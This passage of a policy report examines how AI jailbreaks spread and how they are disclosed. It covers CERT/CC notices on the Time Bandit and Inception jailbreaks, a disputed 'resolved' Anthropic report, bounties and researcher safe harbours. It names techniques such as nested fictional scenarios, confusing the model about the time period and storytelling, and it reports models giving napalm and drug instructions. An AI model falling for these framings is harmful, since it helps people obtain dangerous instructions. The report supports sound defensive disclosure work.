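Blocking the posted prompt may not stop the jailbreak, because readers start to vary it. Suppose the developer's fix stops 95% of new variants, and 20 people each post one. If the variants succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 variants it is over 99%. Everyone then copies the one that works, so a fix that stops 95% of variants may stop far fewer than 95% of users. In the rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues, retraining a filter was much less effective against altered attacks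 than against close copies of the attacks it was trained on.

A jailbreak can also work on models that its finder never tried. According to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), all the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques. Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* reports that HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published a method that it said worked on every major model of the time, including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Those models are old now, and FAR.AI's 2026 results suggest that the companies' defences have since come to differ more in strength. A technique that fails on the best-defended model may still work on several others.

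Finally, a hurried fix can make the filter block more harmless requests. If each fix wrongly blocked another 0.02% of harmless exchanges and the mistakes didn't overlap, 20 fixes would block 0.4%, or 40,000 in every 10 million. A company can avoid some of these errors by retraining the filter on all the reported attacks together and adjusting its threshold, but a developer has little time to do this when a jailbreak of its model is in the news. In the best-documented case, the filter Anthropic added after the Amazon report stopped the reported technique but flagged more ordinary coding work. One case can't show how quickly wrongly blocked requests build up, though CNAS also describes overcorrection as a common result of defending against strong attacks.

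### Prompt-sharing communities

*Do Anything Now* by Shen and colleagues (2024) is the main historical study of shared jailbreaks. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and sorted them into 131 groups of similar prompts. Over the year, sharing shifted from discussion forums towards websites that collect prompts, where visitors can copy one without joining a conversation. The users behind 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, so some of the variation came from sustained work by a few people.

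The researchers then tried the prompts on six language models. Five of the prompts succeeded on 95% of attempts against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions covered 13 subjects, from malware to legal and financial advice, so the 95% is not a success rate for dangerous requests alone. The oldest of the five prompts had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time.

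Later tests found that other old jailbreaks still worked. A team at Ben-Gurion University reported that a technique known for more than seven months was still effective on many leading models, according to Futurism. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, tested 17 AI products and jailbroke all of them in some way. "Do Anything Now" prompts had become less successful, but storytelling still worked well. One product was also still vulnerable to an older attack that makes a model leak its training data.

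We can't infer from these results how long a typical jailbreak lasts, because researchers notice the prompts that keep working. Suppose people post 1,000 prompts, and developers block 990 of them within a week while the other ten last a year. A researcher could truthfully report that year-old jailbreaks still work, although the typical one lasted less than a week. To measure the typical lifetime, someone would have to collect every prompt posted in a given month, test them all at regular intervals on the same products, and record when each one stopped working.

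The typical lifetime of a public bypass would show how quickly companies respond, but an attacker needs only one of the ten bypasses that still work. The 2026 FAR.AI test comes closer to measuring that risk because it used reworded versions of public techniques. None of the combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so old public techniques seem to have become much less useful against the strongest filters, at least for requests about weapons and serious cyberattacks.

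### Two notices from the CERT Coordination Center

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long passed reports of software flaws to the companies that can fix them and then published notices. In early 2025 it began doing the same for jailbreaks.

*ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, 2025) describes a jailbreak called Time Bandit. Dave Kuszmar, an independent researcher, had found that ChatGPT could get the historical period of a conversation wrong and would then answer forbidden questions. When CERT/CC staff tried it, a safeguard removed their prompt and displayed a warning that it broke the rules, but this had no effect on the reply, and ChatGPT still answered.

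CERT/CC told OpenAI about the weakness on 16 December 2024 and published the notice 45 days later, when it described the weakness as mitigated. This resembles disclosure for ordinary software, because one company had one reported flaw and time to act before the public heard of it.

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). The notice described a jailbreak by Kuszmar called Inception, which places one fictional scenario inside another, and one by Jacob Liddle, which starts by asking the model how it should not answer. Inception worked on eight services and Liddle's method on seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. It rated both jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that their reach across services increased the danger.

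CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek 50 days before publication, but Meta only 38 days before and X, for Grok, only 17. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but records no notification to Microsoft. Publishing before the slowest company is ready exposes its customers to everyone, but waiting for it leaves the other companies' customers exposed to anyone who already knows the technique.

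The notice doesn't make clear how well the process worked. CERT/CC says that various companies sent statements and changed their services, but it prints a statement only from DeepSeek. The main text lists DeepSeek as affected by Inception, while the company's own entry lists it as not affected. In its statement, DeepSeek calls the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promises further improvements. The entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X give the status as unknown, so their customers could learn from the notice that a problem had existed, but not whether it had been resolved.

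### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Kuszmar returned to the subject in July 2026 in an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a summary of the article, describes how he and a colleague talked a chatbot playing Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite into explaining card counting and the steps for producing napalm. Many products now contain language models, so a jailbreak can occur where few people expect one. Kuszmar argued that companies should deploy these systems more slowly, disclose more and fund large-scale safety research before building them further into society.

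His dispute with Anthropic became public later in the year. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, says he had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market listing in November, he tried Inception again and found the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

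If Kuszmar is right, the original Inception prompts still worked on Claude nearly 19 months after the CERT/CC notice, far longer than the 240 days in Shen and colleagues' study. Variants are hard to block in advance, but a company can store every prompt it has received and run them all against each new model. Kuszmar's complaint is strongest here, because such a test takes little effort and needs no new research.

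The report does not rule out less damaging explanations. Anthropic may have fixed the models on sale in 2025 and then released newer ones in which the weakness returned. Such regressions can happen, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.2 Astra resisted some jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. "Resolved" might also have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. Neither would excuse leaving the researcher without an answer, but each would call for a different remedy.

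The practical danger is also uncertain. Kuszmar obtained recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant from the models he tested, but iGuRu.gr doesn't say which of these came from Claude. Instructions for a Molotov cocktail add little to a person's ability to cause harm, and Anthropic's strongest filters were never meant to cover them. Detailed help with enriching uranium would be far more serious and would mean that the filters for nuclear weapons had failed. An independent tester would need the prompts, the model's version and the complete replies to settle the matter.

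### The case for publishing

The dispute illustrates one argument for publishing bypasses, which is that outsiders can otherwise learn about a developer's safeguards only from the developer. The public knows the results of Anthropic's 2025 bounty because Anthropic chose to publish them. A company that found embarrassing weaknesses in a private test could keep them secret and continue giving customers the same reassuring description. Kuszmar could question the word "resolved" because he already had the prompts and could try them.

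Publication also pressures a company to act. Even Gleave, whom developers listen to, complains about how they handle his reports, and a researcher without his contacts has little influence beyond the option of going public. The pressure can be excessive, as when a report led to the shutdown of Fable 5, but without any pressure a developer may give an unpaid researcher's report low priority.

Sharing bypasses in public also helps more companies defend their models. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that open discussion of models' weaknesses would help people develop and deploy them responsibly. Their two explanations of why jailbreaks work, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, have since helped defenders, including those at companies whose models the team never tested and who would not have benefited from a confidential report to OpenAI and Anthropic.

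Secrecy can also do harm, since a jailbreak can circulate among attackers without the developer's knowledge. The Star reports that some people share their jailbreaks widely, while others hoard them so that companies won't block them. Suppose 1,000 people use a public jailbreak for a week before the company blocks it, and ten people use a private one for 100 weeks. Both give attackers 1,000 person-weeks of access. The private group may also be more determined, so its jailbreak could do more harm.

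The case for publishing flaws is weaker for jailbreaks than for ordinary software. People often defend publication in software security by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about a flaw. Anthropic quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure is nearly always "clearly in the national interest". But thousands of companies can install a patch for a flaw in shared software, while only the developer can retrain a hosted model or its filters. Other people can take limited steps, such as adding a filter to their own product or choosing another model, but they don't need a working prompt to do either.

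### Between publication and silence

Most researchers therefore try to get some of these benefits without giving attackers a finished tool. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results before publishing, described how the attacks worked, and left out the prompts for the strongest ones. The UK institute also told both companies before it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking in 2026, but it withheld the code and parts of the method as well as the attack strings.

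Withholding the code protects people only if the attack is hard to rebuild. A company researcher took weeks to reproduce Boundary Point Jailbreaking, even with help from AISI. Describing a simple role-play jailbreak, however, reveals nearly the whole prompt. CERT/CC published no complete prompt for Inception, but anyone who understands its description could try writing one in minutes. Capable coding agents may also help people rebuild complex attacks faster, so withholding code could be less useful in a year, even where it is adequate today.

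The institute's approach also makes the results harder to check, because outside researchers can't run the code. AISI partly made up for this by having Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the main claims. Their confirmation is persuasive because the result was unfavourable to both companies. It would be less persuasive if a developer were confirming that its own filter had held.

A bounty programme offers people money to report bypasses privately. In July 2026, Anthropic opened one on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a programme gives outsiders an official place to send findings, but the company still decides which reports count. Anthropic doesn't treat every bypass as a security problem. It doesn't object, for example, when people get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it, because it publishes those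 itself.

Some bounties also impose secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's biology questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies and anything they found. Secrecy is reasonable for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon. But a participant who discovers that the same technique works on a competitor's model may be unable to warn that competitor, and can't contradict OpenAI if it plays down the result.

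Anthropic's severity scale creates another difficulty for researchers who report in confidence, because a secret jailbreak scores lower for discoverability than a public one. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it means that confidential findings get a lower rating and may take longer to be fixed. The scale could therefore encourage researchers to publish early unless the company also sets deadlines for confidential reports.

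Pliny the Liberator is known for announcing his successes, but in July 2026 he withheld a jailbreak that he claimed was universal. Withholding a prompt prevents other people from copying it. But without the method, the public can't tell whether it is a serious universal jailbreak or one that works only on easy questions, and the developer can't fix the weakness unless the finder shares it privately.

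The main choices differ in who receives the working method and what other people can check:

| Choice | Who gets the working method | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Post the prompt | Everyone | Whether it works on any model they can use |
| Describe the technique but withhold the prompt or code | The developers, and anyone able to rebuild it | The reasoning, plus any results the developers confirm |
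| Report through a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The coordinator and the companies it notifies | That the coordinator received a report, and any company statements |
| Report privately or through a bounty | The developer | Only what the developer or the contract allows |
| Tell nobody how it works | The finder | Almost nothing |

For a jailbreak that could cause severe harm, the best default seems to be warning the developers first, then describing the technique publicly without posting the prompt. Once the developers have the prompt, posting it helps defenders little and leaves unskilled attackers with no work to do. For a prompt that only makes a chatbot rude, open publication does much less harm, and a confidential process may not be worth the inconvenience.

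### Why the software model fits badly

These practices come from coordinated disclosure in software security. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details after the patch is out or a deadline has passed. In one respect, this process suits hosted AI systems better than ordinary software, whose users may leave a patch uninstalled for years.

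The larger problem is deciding when a jailbreak is fixed. A programmer can often fix a software bug by replacing the faulty line of code, but retraining a model or a filter only moves the boundary that a jailbreak exploits. Researchers who wait for a complete fix before publishing a jailbreak might therefore never publish it.

Even for a single prompt, a fix may only reduce a jailbreak's success rate, because a model's answers vary. Suppose a jailbreak worked on 20% of attempts and the developer reduced this to 1%. A researcher who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If it does succeed, the researcher can correctly report that the jailbreak still works, while the developer can correctly report a 95% reduction. A label such as "resolved" hides this disagreement. A more useful report would include the success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts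 and the model version.

Choosing when to publish a flaw is also harder when several companies share it, because one company's announcement of a fix can alert attackers to look for the flaw elsewhere. Some of the companies on CERT/CC's list also publish model weights, so some users would still not have installed the fix whenever the flaw was published.

The testing process that CNAS proposes for CAISI and the National Security Agency would also cover disclosure. The two agencies would authorise publication in a way that limits the risk, and would meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. This would solve some of the problems in the CERT/CC notice, because the agencies could check for themselves which models were affected. The process would also give officials power over what researchers may reveal. Some researchers may hesitate to give the National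 Security Agency that power, because it both defends against software flaws and uses them for spying.

### Protection for researchers

Whichever course researchers choose, they may have broken a developer's terms of use by the time they have something to report. Testing a filter means sending many forbidden requests and triggering many flags, a pattern that account monitoring is designed to detect. Unlike AISI, independent researchers have no exemption from bans. One who lost an account halfway through a study could not finish it or check later whether the developer had fixed the weakness.

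In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. The company gives up little by promising not to sue, since it could still act against anyone who used a jailbreak to do harm.

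Protecting accounts is riskier because criminals would also want accounts that the company won't close, so somebody has to check who the researchers are. If the company does this itself, it can turn away its critics, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organisations such as universities could approve applicants. The company could still monitor the approved accounts and stop anyone who seemed to be collecting usable weapons instructions rather than measuring a weakness.

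Existing legal protection is incomplete. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also concerns security flaws, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has one if a user can get it to give a forbidden answer. Researchers outside the United States would have to consider other laws too.

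*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect. With the shared system, Kuszmar could have filed one report on Inception and had it reach all eight services, including Copilot. The companies would still have needed to test the prompts on each new model.
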